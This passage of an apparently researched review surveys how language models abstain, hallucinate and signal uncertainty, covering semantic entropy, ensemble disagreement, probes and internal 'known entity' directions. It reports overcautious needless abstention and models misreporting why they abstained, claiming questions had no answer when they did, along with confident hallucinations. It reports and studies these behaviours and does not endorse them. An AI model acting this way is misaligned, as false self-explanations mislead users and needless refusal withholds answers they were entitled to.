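Suppose a question is clearly complete, but the model has only a 1% chance of answering it correctly. Abstaining loses a point, while guessing gains 0.01 on average. Without the penalty, a model could score well by declining too often. But the penalty also means that this reward trains a model to point out when a question is missing information, and to guess when it hasn't learned the answer. Training a model to abstain when it hasn't learned a birthday would require a separate reward.

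### Mistaking its own limits for the question's

Training can also produce abstentions that have little to do with ignorance. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on logic problems in which a set of statements makes a conclusion either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, with its accuracy falling from 62% to 23% on the harder of two datasets. The added option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

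The wording of the option hardly mattered. Models chose "I don't know", "Indeterminate" and even unrelated words such as "Cerulean" about as often as "Unknown". One model described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

When the researchers removed the extra option and asked the models the questions they had declined, the models answered about 66% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the models could solve a share k of these problems and guessed on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k = 0.32. By this estimate, the models could solve about a third of the problems they had declined and could not solve the other two-thirds.

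In a separate test, Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they were not able to answer or because the question had no answer. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases. All of these questions had answers, so that explanation was wrong whether or not the model could have solved the problem, and a user who believed it would stop looking for an answer that exists.

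In the full versions of these datasets, "Unknown" is the correct label for conclusions that the statements leave open. A model that chose it may therefore have made an error of logic instead of declining to answer, and its explanation would then at least be consistent with its choice. The models did choose "Unknown" far more often on problems where it was the correct label. Even under this reading, the practical problem remains, because the models almost never reported that the difficulty might be theirs.

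Ling and colleagues trace the confusion to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. One training example may end in an abstention because the question has no answer, and another because the question was too hard, but the model gets the same signal from both because the replies are alike. The tuned versions of the smaller Gemma 4 models abstained much more than the base versions, but most of that difference disappeared in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Larger size seems to reduce needless abstention, although the researchers did not test whether it also corrects the explanations.

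### How often current models abstain

The best recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall across several professional fields. Its main index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one (a penalty of 1), so a model scores above zero when it gives more right answers than wrong ones. Under this rule, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 67.

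In the next table, the index is treated as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and the remaining figures are calculated from the published accuracy. The last column is the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right.

| Model, at its highest setting | Index | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
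| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

*Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) quotes the same 86% for GPT-5.5 from the leaderboard, which supports the arithmetic. Comparisons between rows are rough because the question set changed in October 2026.

Errors have fallen a great deal, mostly because the models answer more questions correctly. Between the first row and the last, right answers rose by 22 points and abstentions by only 3. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains. Some of those errors may be reasonable, since a calibrated model that answers whenever its confidence is at least 50% will sometimes be wrong.

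A model that knows very little can still achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Rates also vary widely among large models. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev reported rates of 28% for GLM-5.2 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Major leaderboards have started to count errors as well. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5% in the October 2026 version of its general index. Suppose a model is right on 40% of the questions, wrong on 30% and declines the other 30%. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and if non-hallucination is 100% minus that rate, the test adds 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 points to the index. If the model instead guessed on the questions it had declined and got a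 third of them right, its accuracy would rise to 50%, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, and the test would add only 5 points.

The November index for decision models takes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and adds an option to decline, worded in ten different ways. The varied wording makes it harder for developers to train a model on one fixed phrase. It would not reveal a model that picks the extra option regardless of its content, as the models in Ling and colleagues' study did, though their results suggest that this is a smaller problem on multiple-choice questions.

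## Can the two kinds be told apart from a model's answers?

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate a large language model's ignorance from its answers, because retraining the model is expensive and asking it the same question several times is easy. No formula based on a single answer distribution can separate ignorance from ambiguity, so a method needs something more, such as a second model, a reworded question or an answer inserted in the prompt.

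### Semantic entropy

The best-known method, semantic entropy, has no such component. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to catch answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change from run to run. For instance, a model might sometimes say that the drug sotorasib targets the protein KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

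The method samples ten answers to the same prompt. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups. When a model's probabilities aren't available, using the share of the ten answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose we ask "Which of the Beatles was born first?" ten times and get ten differently worded sentences, of which five name Ringo, three John and two Paul. If every wording counts as a separate outcome, the entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats. The semantic entropy is

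−0.5 log 0.5 − 0.3 log 0.3 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 1.03

If all ten sentences named Ringo, it would be zero.

The grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" does not entail "1 October 1998", so they form two groups. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model's answers about the launch of a television service were consistent, but its score was too high for this reason.

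Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. AUC here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Farquhar and colleagues say that they do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Ten answers to "Name one of the Beatles" could also split five, three and two, giving the same score of 1.03 even though every answer is correct. If a model answered "John" all ten times when asked which Beatle was born first, the score would be zero, even though the correct answer is Ringo.

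Models repeat the same wrong answer across samples often enough to matter. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 samples per question on hard science and mathematics problems. In one set of results on the science questions, the samples agreed strongly on 77% of entries, and 48% of those entries were wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten resamplings. Among answers given with at least 95% confidence, agreement between samples had an AUC of only 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the probabilities in the model's final layer did better, at 0.69 and 0.73. Ten samples give only a rough measure of agreement, since an answer with a probability of 5% fails to appear in ten draws 60% of the time.

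### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models that make predictions for the same question. The standard way to split its uncertainty is

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Researchers treat the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement is also the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. The table shows two models that split their probability between John and Ringo.

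| Model A: John / Ringo | Model B: John / Ringo | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | 20% / 80% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain the reasoning behind these labels in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. Training moves every model towards the truth, so models that have learned the answer agree. Models that have not learned it should disagree, because they started from different settings.

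But models can also be ignorant in the same way. If neither has learned which of the two was born first, both may give each name 50%, and the formula then classifies all of their ignorance as aleatoric.

High disagreement between models can also wrongly suggest ignorance. John and Ringo are both right answers to "Name a Beatle who was born in 1940." If model A always says John and model B always says Ringo, they disagree as much as possible. Yet if people give the two names equally often, the models' average prediction matches the true distribution exactly. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any level of disagreement, there is a possible true distribution for which the ensemble's average prediction has no epistemic uncertainty.

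Disagreement is more useful on questions with one right answer. It can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so high disagreement means high entropy, which reliably indicates ignorance on these questions.

Training several large models just to compare them is too expensive for most purposes, so researchers use substitutes. Hou and colleagues gave ChatGPT five different sets of examples in the prompt and treated the answers as if they came from five models. They tested this on AmbigQA, which mixes ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The part of the uncertainty that was supposed to be aleatoric, meaning due to ambiguity, averaged 0.13 for both kinds of question, so it did not detect ambiguity.

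### Several readings of one question

Hou and colleagues' own method keeps the model fixed and varies the question. A language model writes several clarifications, each of which settles on one reading, and the main model answers each clarified version. The formula is the same as for an ensemble, but the labels swap places:

ambiguity = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions for each reading

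"Who won the 2023 World Cup?" could refer to women's football, men's rugby or men's cricket. In this example, the three readings are equally likely, and the model always answers Spain for football and South Africa for rugby but divides its answers for cricket equally between Australia and India. Averaged over the readings, its prediction gives 1/3 each to Spain and South Africa and 1/6 each to Australia and India, which has an entropy of 1.33 nats. The average entropy for a single reading is 0.69/3 = 0.23 nats, all of it from uncertainty about cricket. The remaining 1.10 nats, equal to log 3, comes from having three readings with different answers.

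On 200 AmbigQA questions, this ambiguity score separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUC of 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. Semantic entropy and asking the model directly each reached only 0.55. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports nearly the same figure, 0.54, for semantic entropy with a different model.

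Hou and colleagues' score rose to 0.90 when they used clarifications from the dataset's human annotators, so most of the difficulty is in noticing the possible readings. Ignorance can keep a model from noticing them. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA are apparent only after reading a Wikipedia page or two, and a model that has never learned of a rugby World Cup cannot propose it as a reading. On a second dataset, which Hou and colleagues built to contain obvious ambiguities, the score reached 0.81 even with clarifications by GPT-3.5.

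A system using this method can also show the clarifications to the user and ask which one applies. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* extends the idea by dividing the ambiguity score among the parts of the question, which would show the user what to reword.

However, the method measures only underspecification. "Name one component of the fire triangle" is already clear but has several correct answers, so clarifying it would leave all of the model's uncertainty in the remainder. That uncertainty would look like ignorance even if the model's probabilities matched the true distribution of answers. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder estimates epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguous wording is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. The method also misses confident errors, because a model that always names the same wrong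 cricket champion adds nothing to the remainder.

### Planting an answer in the prompt

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 for questions that have several answers. The software samples an answer, adds it to the prompt as a possible answer and repeats the question. As Tomov and colleagues describe the idea, a model that has the relevant knowledge should be less likely to change its answer because of a wrong suggestion.

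Kang and colleagues give the formula. It compares the joint distribution of the sampled answers with what it would be if they were independent:

dependence = KL(joint distribution || product of the separate distributions)

Suppose a model gives each of the four Beatles 25% when asked to name one, and still does so after the prompt has suggested John. Its two answers are independent, so the score is zero. Suppose it also gives each name 25% when asked which Beatle was born first, but raises a name to 70% after the prompt suggests it, leaving 10% for each of the others. The score is then log 4 minus the entropy of the second answer, or 1.39 − 0.94 = 0.45 nats. The first answers have the same probabilities for both questions, and only the answers after a suggestion differ.

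The method's weak point is its assumption that a suggested answer sways only a model that doesn't know the answer. A model that knows the answer might still repeat a suggested name because text tends to repeat itself, or because its post-training rewarded agreement with users. It might also avoid the suggested name, as a person does when someone else has just named John and asks for another Beatle. Tomov and colleagues call the method's assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models handle conflicts between a prompt and what they have learned. The method also gives a score of zero to a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer, as semantic entropy does.

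Reports also differ on how well the method works. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) report that it outperformed simpler methods mainly on questions with several answers, but Tomov and colleagues found it ineffective on such questions.

### A test with several valid answers

A proper test of these methods requires the true distribution of answers. Tomov and colleagues estimated it for 468 questions from MAQA, a collection of questions with several answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They reworded each question to ask for exactly one answer, then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a key term from the question and one of the valid answers. They used a language model to check whether each passage stated the relevant fact, and took each answer's share of the confirmed passages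 as its true probability. They dropped any question if they could not find all of its valid answers.

They then sampled 30 answers per question from each model, grouped them by meaning and calculated the KL divergence from the true distribution. A good method should give higher scores to questions with a higher divergence. The AUC in this test is the chance that a method ranks two questions in the right order.

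The six models were the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For comparison, the researchers used TriviaQA, whose questions have one accepted answer. The table gives the results for base Gemma.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| One minus the probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
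| Entropy weighted by relevance to the meaning | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Iterative prompting (a planted answer) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among the three model families | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a larger model's internal activations. Here, the probes were given the activations from just before the larger model began its answer and were trained to predict the divergence.

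No method did well on the questions with several answers. Across all six models, scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 on MAQA and from 0.56 to 0.67 on AmbigQA. Tomov and colleagues describe this as close to random, which fits MAQA better than AmbigQA. A simpler version of the test used Gemma's semantic entropy to separate questions with a divergence above log 2 from those below it. The score was 0.75 on AmbigQA but only 0.56 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues attribute the better result on AmbigQA to its many questions with almost no ambiguity.

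The probes did somewhat better than the main results suggest. When Tomov and colleagues trained them for the simpler test, both of Gemma's probes scored 0.69 on MAQA, while the best method based on its answers scored 0.63. This gap may mean that the probes capture a little information beyond the answer distribution, although Tomov and colleagues conclude that they capture none. The evidence is weak, since a probe learns from labelled examples and might only pick up which topics are hard.

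The methods' performance fell steadily as questions became more ambiguous. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods did worse than chance, meaning their higher scores tended to go with lower epistemic uncertainty. We would expect this reversal for entropy when a question has many equally good answers.

Larger models made the problem worse. The next table shows the AUC of semantic entropy for four sizes of Gemma 3.

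| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model often knows none of the valid answers and guesses widely, so its entropy still reflects ignorance. The larger models came closer to the true answer distributions, and more of their remaining entropy came from the ambiguity of the questions. Semantic entropy therefore became a better measure of ignorance with model size on TriviaQA but a worse one on MAQA. A developer who tested it only on TriviaQA would wrongly conclude that it generally works better on larger models.

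Post-training made the models give the same answer nearly every time on most questions, even when several answers were valid, which left little variation to measure. For Gemma, this lowered the AUC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA from 0.91 to 0.76.

Tests like this are still unusual. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on TriviaQA, school mathematics and programming. None of these tasks comes with a distribution over valid answers, so the comparison cannot show which methods would handle ambiguity.

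### Is corpus frequency the right standard?

The weakest part of the test is its definition of the truth. It assumes that a good model should give a fact as an answer as often as Wikipedia mentions it, which is not obvious. Tomov and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that models learn from such text, and they cite earlier work in which models' probabilities on factual questions correlated with these counts. But they concede that nobody has shown that a model's probabilities would approach the counts with unlimited data.

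They also checked whether the results depended on the corpus. When they replaced Wikipedia with RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama's training data, the AUC of Gemma's semantic entropy stayed at 0.55 on MAQA and went from 0.66 to 0.65 on AmbigQA. With the Pile, another large corpus, it was 0.53 on MAQA and 0.60 on AmbigQA. They also treated the counts as noisy estimates of the true probabilities. The more noise they allowed for, the worse the methods did, with AUC falling to 0.50 on MAQA and 0.56 on AmbigQA.

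These checks address counting errors but not the objection to using counts at all, because the counts from all three corpora measure how often people write something down. Adding noise to the target would lower almost any method's score, so that result does little to support the standard.

The choice matters because, as the *Frozen* example showed, a model can differ from the corpus frequencies without giving a wrong answer. A model that always names Elsa, who has 67% of the Wikipedia counts, has an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.9 nats on this test, even after the researchers' adjustment that gives unseen answers a probability of 1%. A model that says Elsa 60% of the time, Anna 30% and a wrong name 10% scores only about 0.1 nats. A method that correctly ranked the second model as more likely to err would therefore have the order wrong according to this test. This problem especially affects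 post-trained models, which often settle on one answer.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues provide evidence that does not depend on corpus frequencies. They tested whether six uncertainty scores predicted outright errors, counting any accepted answer as correct. Higher uncertainty clearly went with more errors on unambiguous questions, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was similar whether uncertainty was high or low. Giving the error predictor information about each question's ambiguity improved its predictions, in some cases by more than 10 points on a measure of how well it picked out answers to reject. This supports Tomov and colleagues' explanation that the missing information is how ambiguous a question is.

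The improvement extended to TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. This makes TriviaQA a less clean comparison than it appears, so the contrast in Tomov and colleagues' table may be slightly too small.

Asking a model for all the valid answers at once may make ambiguity easier to tell from ignorance. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues, who created MAQA, found that entropy and consistency remained good indicators of a model's ignorance on questions with several answers. Tomov and colleagues point out that Yang and colleagues asked models for all the valid answers together. "Name every component of the fire triangle" has only one complete answer, so variation between a model's lists is more likely to come from ignorance. This won't help with questions such as "Name a good book", for which nobody could write the full list.

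### Catching a repeated wrong answer

When one model repeats the same mistake, another may not share it. Hamidieh and colleagues built a method on this idea that needs only the text of the answers. It uses a similarity score for each pair of answers, close to 1 if they mean the same thing:

own spread = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of other models

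epistemic estimate = total − own spread

Suppose a model always says that John was born first, while four other models always answer Ringo, Ringo, Paul and John respectively. If two answers have a similarity of 1 when they give the same name and 0 otherwise, the model's own spread is 0 and the total is 0.75. The epistemic estimate is the difference, 0.75, although semantic entropy would be 0.

The main tests used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. They compared the total, computed from two answers per model, with the spread of ten answers from one model, so both approaches used ten samples. On average, the total predicted errors better than the spread on all ten tasks. The largest gain in AUC, 0.15, was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, the total raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for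 Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The epistemic estimate was most useful where the model's answers hardly varied. Among the 5% of cases where they varied least, it was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference faded as the answers varied more.

The epistemic estimate is also unreliable when a question has several valid answers. If one model always names John as a Beatle and the others name Paul, George and Ringo, the estimate is high even though every answer is correct. On AmbigQA, rejecting the 20% of answers with the highest epistemic estimates left an accuracy of 53.2%, compared with 59.5% when rejecting by the spread of a model's own answers. Rejecting by the total of the two measures did slightly better, at 60.2%. The method also did poorly on summaries, since a text can have many good ones.

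The epistemic estimate can also flag a model for being the only one that has learned the right answer. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the estimate worked worst on tasks where different models succeeded on different questions. It worked best where the models mostly got the same questions right and gave different answers when they were wrong.

That pattern does not hold if models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that have no publicly known connection but gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Ding also found that different companies' models shared confident errors more often than chance would explain.

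*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on questions about the Colombian legal system, the models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. However, at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so when the vote was wrong, the models nearly always disagreed, and that disagreement could serve as a warning. Comparing only two or three models would miss many more of the shared errors.

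When models make similar forecasting errors, it is hard to tell whether the cause is ignorance or chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But if an error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, some correlation is unavoidable. Three models that correctly gave 50% to every toss of a fair coin would have perfectly correlated errors, because all three would miss each outcome by the same amount in the same direction. The 0.77 figure therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, though the lower correlations among people suggest that chance does not fully explain it.

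*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. As models improve, comparing their answers may therefore catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

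## Do models register their own ignorance internally?

Researchers often can't tell ambiguity from ignorance by comparing a model's answers, so they have also examined its activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the output. A model might give each name 25% after both "Name one of the Beatles" and "Which of the Beatles was born first?", but its activations must differ somewhere because the prompts differ. If the activations indicate that the second question has only one answer, a researcher could infer from the even probabilities that the model doesn't know it.

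### Where the output loses information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, which we can call the token's state. Each layer updates the states in two ways. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's state separately. The model adds every update to what was there before:

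final state = initial state + sum of all updates

To predict the next token, the model rescales the last token's final state to a standard size and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. The softmax then turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

The analysis in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) implies that little information is lost in the last step, when the model turns its final state into token probabilities. Many states do lead to the same distribution, which is a common explanation of why activations hold more than the output. But although rescaling discards the state's overall size and the softmax ignores any constant added to every score, the matrix that produces the scores generally preserves the rest. Someone with the exact probabilities of all 100,000 tokens could in principle recover the rescaled state.

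Most of the information is lost before and after this step. Before it, updates of +3 and −1 give the same total as +1 and +1, so the final state doesn't show whether one part of the model partly cancelled another's update. Afterwards, researchers usually reduce the 100,000 probabilities to a single number, such as the entropy, or to ten sampled answers grouped by meaning.

Activations can't guarantee that a model's prediction is right or wrong either. As in the proof about output distributions, the same activations are compatible with a truth that matches the prediction and with one that contradicts it. A measure based on activations can work only if certain activations tend to occur with certain truths in the text people actually write, and researchers have to test that by experiment.

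Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, describe what such a measure would ideally estimate. They compare the model with an ideal version of itself, which has the same weights but a perfect prompt, and prove that

epistemic uncertainty ≤ 2 × (size of the matrix) × (distance between the ideal state and the actual state)

A state close to the ideal one therefore guarantees low epistemic uncertainty, but a distant state may also have low uncertainty, because the difference may hardly affect the probabilities. Nobody has access to the ideal state, so for questions about a supplied passage, Bakman and colleagues estimate the gap from whether the model relies on the passage, whether it understands the passage, and whether it is being honest. Their score beat earlier methods by up to 13 points on a measure of how well a score identifies answers to reject. But the passage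 supplies the facts, so we can infer little from this result about facts that a model never learned.

### What a probe can show

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in a state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probe's estimate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the state, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. If the estimates are accurate on new examples, the state contains the information in a form that is easy to extract.

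A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To establish that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. The probe may also be detecting something other than ignorance. If a model gets most questions about Hungarian football wrong, a probe trained on its mistakes may learn to detect questions about Hungarian football.

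### A larger model as the answer key

Ahdritz and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on individual tokens of ordinary text. They used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth and trained probes on a smaller one. They selected tokens where the small model's prediction had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, equivalent to an even choice among four to eight options.

They then checked the large model's entropy at the same point in the text. If it was about 0.2 bits or less, roughly the entropy of a 97%–3% split between two tokens, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If it too was between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled the uncertainty aleatoric. The probe had to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

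Ahdritz and colleagues took several precautions that made the task harder. The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could do well across all tokens just by reading off the small model's entropy. This hardly helps within the narrow band, where the best possible entropy threshold reached an AUC of only 0.54 for the LLaMA models. They also balanced the tokens that came just before the predicted one, because a full stop, for instance, usually leads to high entropy. For LLaMA, they used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the large model could not have memorized them.

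The table shows the AUC of linear probes trained only on Wikipedia.

| Small model / large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B / 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B / 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The transfer to other kinds of text suggests that the probes learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia, though the result for code is much weaker in the Pythia models. The test also leaves out tokens where the large model's entropy was between the two groups. When the researchers included them, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B on Wikipedia fell from about 85% to 75%.

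The labels are also imperfect. If neither model has learned an obscure person's birthday, both models' predictions have high entropy, and the method labels the small model's ignorance aleatoric. It therefore mislabels many facts that appear only once in training data. Memorization causes the opposite error, because a large model that has memorized a passage is confident even about words that could have been different.

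A simpler explanation is that the probes detect places where only one word can be right. The tokens with epistemic labels tended to be dates, names and technical terms. A probe that recognized such places would do well on this test, because the entropy band already ensures that the small model is uncertain. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude something similar, that language models "know what is *knowable*". That would be enough to distinguish the two Beatles questions, but it would not reveal confident errors, which the entropy band excludes.

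### Will the model copy a hint?

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels and no access to activations. Their in-context learning test gives the model each of its most likely next tokens as a hint, one at a time. For the lake example, the prompt would be "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", a document separator, and then "Vänern is the largest lake in". A model that lacks the fact should tend to copy the hint, so its entropy should fall. After "Vänern is", a hint such as "deep" should make little difference, because one writer's choice of adjective is weak evidence of the next writer's. The score is the lowest entropy any hint produces.

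The researchers first checked that a transformer can learn to treat the two cases differently. They trained a small one on made-up yes-or-no questions, each labeled with its type. Questions of one type had a fixed answer, while the answer to the other type was random each time. The model learned to copy a hint only for the fixed-answer questions, whether or not the hint was right.

Real text has no such labels, and the results on it were weaker. The AUC was between 0.68 and 0.71 for LLaMA 7B and 0.61 for LLaMA 30B, compared with at most 0.56 from entropy alone. Without a separator between the hint and the question, the AUC dropped to 0.56. The test failed on Pythia, with scores of 0.53 to 0.54. Like planting an answer in a question, the method assumes that only ignorance makes a model suggestible. The failure on Pythia shows that how well this assumption holds varies between model families.

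The test does suggest why pretraining might produce an internal distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. Earlier text often supplies a fact the model lacks, but it rarely determines which adjective comes next. A model that separated the two cases could predict text better by copying from earlier text only when that helps.

### Self-assessment before answering

An older approach is to train a model to predict its own success. Kadavath and colleagues did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". According to Ahdritz and colleagues, the predictions were accurate on questions like those in training and still informative on other kinds. They also rose when the prompt included relevant hints.

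*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) implements P(IK) as a single linear layer. One version reads the state after the last token, and another reads it right after the question, before the model answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes semantic-entropy probes, which use a similar linear layer to predict the semantic entropy that repeated sampling would give. These probes avoid the repeated sampling but should have the same weakness, since an accurate probe would also give a high score to "Name one of the Beatles", which has several correct answers.

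Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, use a method that requires no training. They ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately and read the probability of "Yes" without generating a reply. They also apply the output matrix to the hidden states at earlier layers and tokens to get a probability of "Yes" for each layer and token, then average these probabilities, with more weight on the last layer and the last token.

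On two sets of factual questions and one of school mathematics, this average predicted whether the model's answer would be right with a mean AUC of 0.60 for a 3.8-billion-parameter model, 0.64 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.67 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Using only the last layer and token gave 0.60, 0.56 and 0.61, so including earlier states improved the predictions for the two larger models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best single reading on mathematics came from layer 27, several layers before the output.

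These scores are modest, but the method is fast. With the largest model, it took 0.3 seconds per mathematics question and reached an AUC of 0.67. Semantic entropy took 152 seconds and reached 0.60, while using the probability of the model's full answer took 25 seconds and reached 0.69.

### Circuits that respond to familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a more specific signal for names. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to examine the state at the last token of each name. This tool rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and these directions often correspond to recognizable features of the text.

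Across all four categories, one direction was active almost only on unknown names, such as the invented player Wilson Brown, the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Another was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The best directions were in the middle layers.

To test whether the models use these directions, Ferrando and colleagues changed the states directly:

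new state = old state + strength × direction

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the smaller model refuse almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. These additions were large, about twice the size of the state itself. In a cleaner test, altering the weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction greatly reduced refusals about unknown names. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

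Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the same directions control refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to teach the model to distinguish internally between familiar and unfamiliar names, perhaps because this helps it predict text, and post-training then seems to connect this distinction to refusing. When the "unknown" direction is active, later attention heads that extract facts about a name also pay less attention to it.

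IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Anthropic's researchers found something similar in Claude. The model declined to answer unfamiliar questions by default, but "known entity" circuits overrode this, sometimes wrongly. For example, a model may have seen Adam Kalai's name on many papers but never his birthday, and a circuit that responds only to the name might then let it guess the date.

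The directions also have little effect on a model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given name, its answers favored "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly. They warn that the mechanism may be specific to recalling facts about names.

They did find a more general feature in a small chat model. Its activation just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. The feature was also active on ordinary web text, for example in a sentence saying that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It therefore responds to descriptions of other people's ignorance as well as predicting the model's own errors, which is consistent with the model having learned about ignorance from what people wrote about it.

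### Answering despite an internal warning

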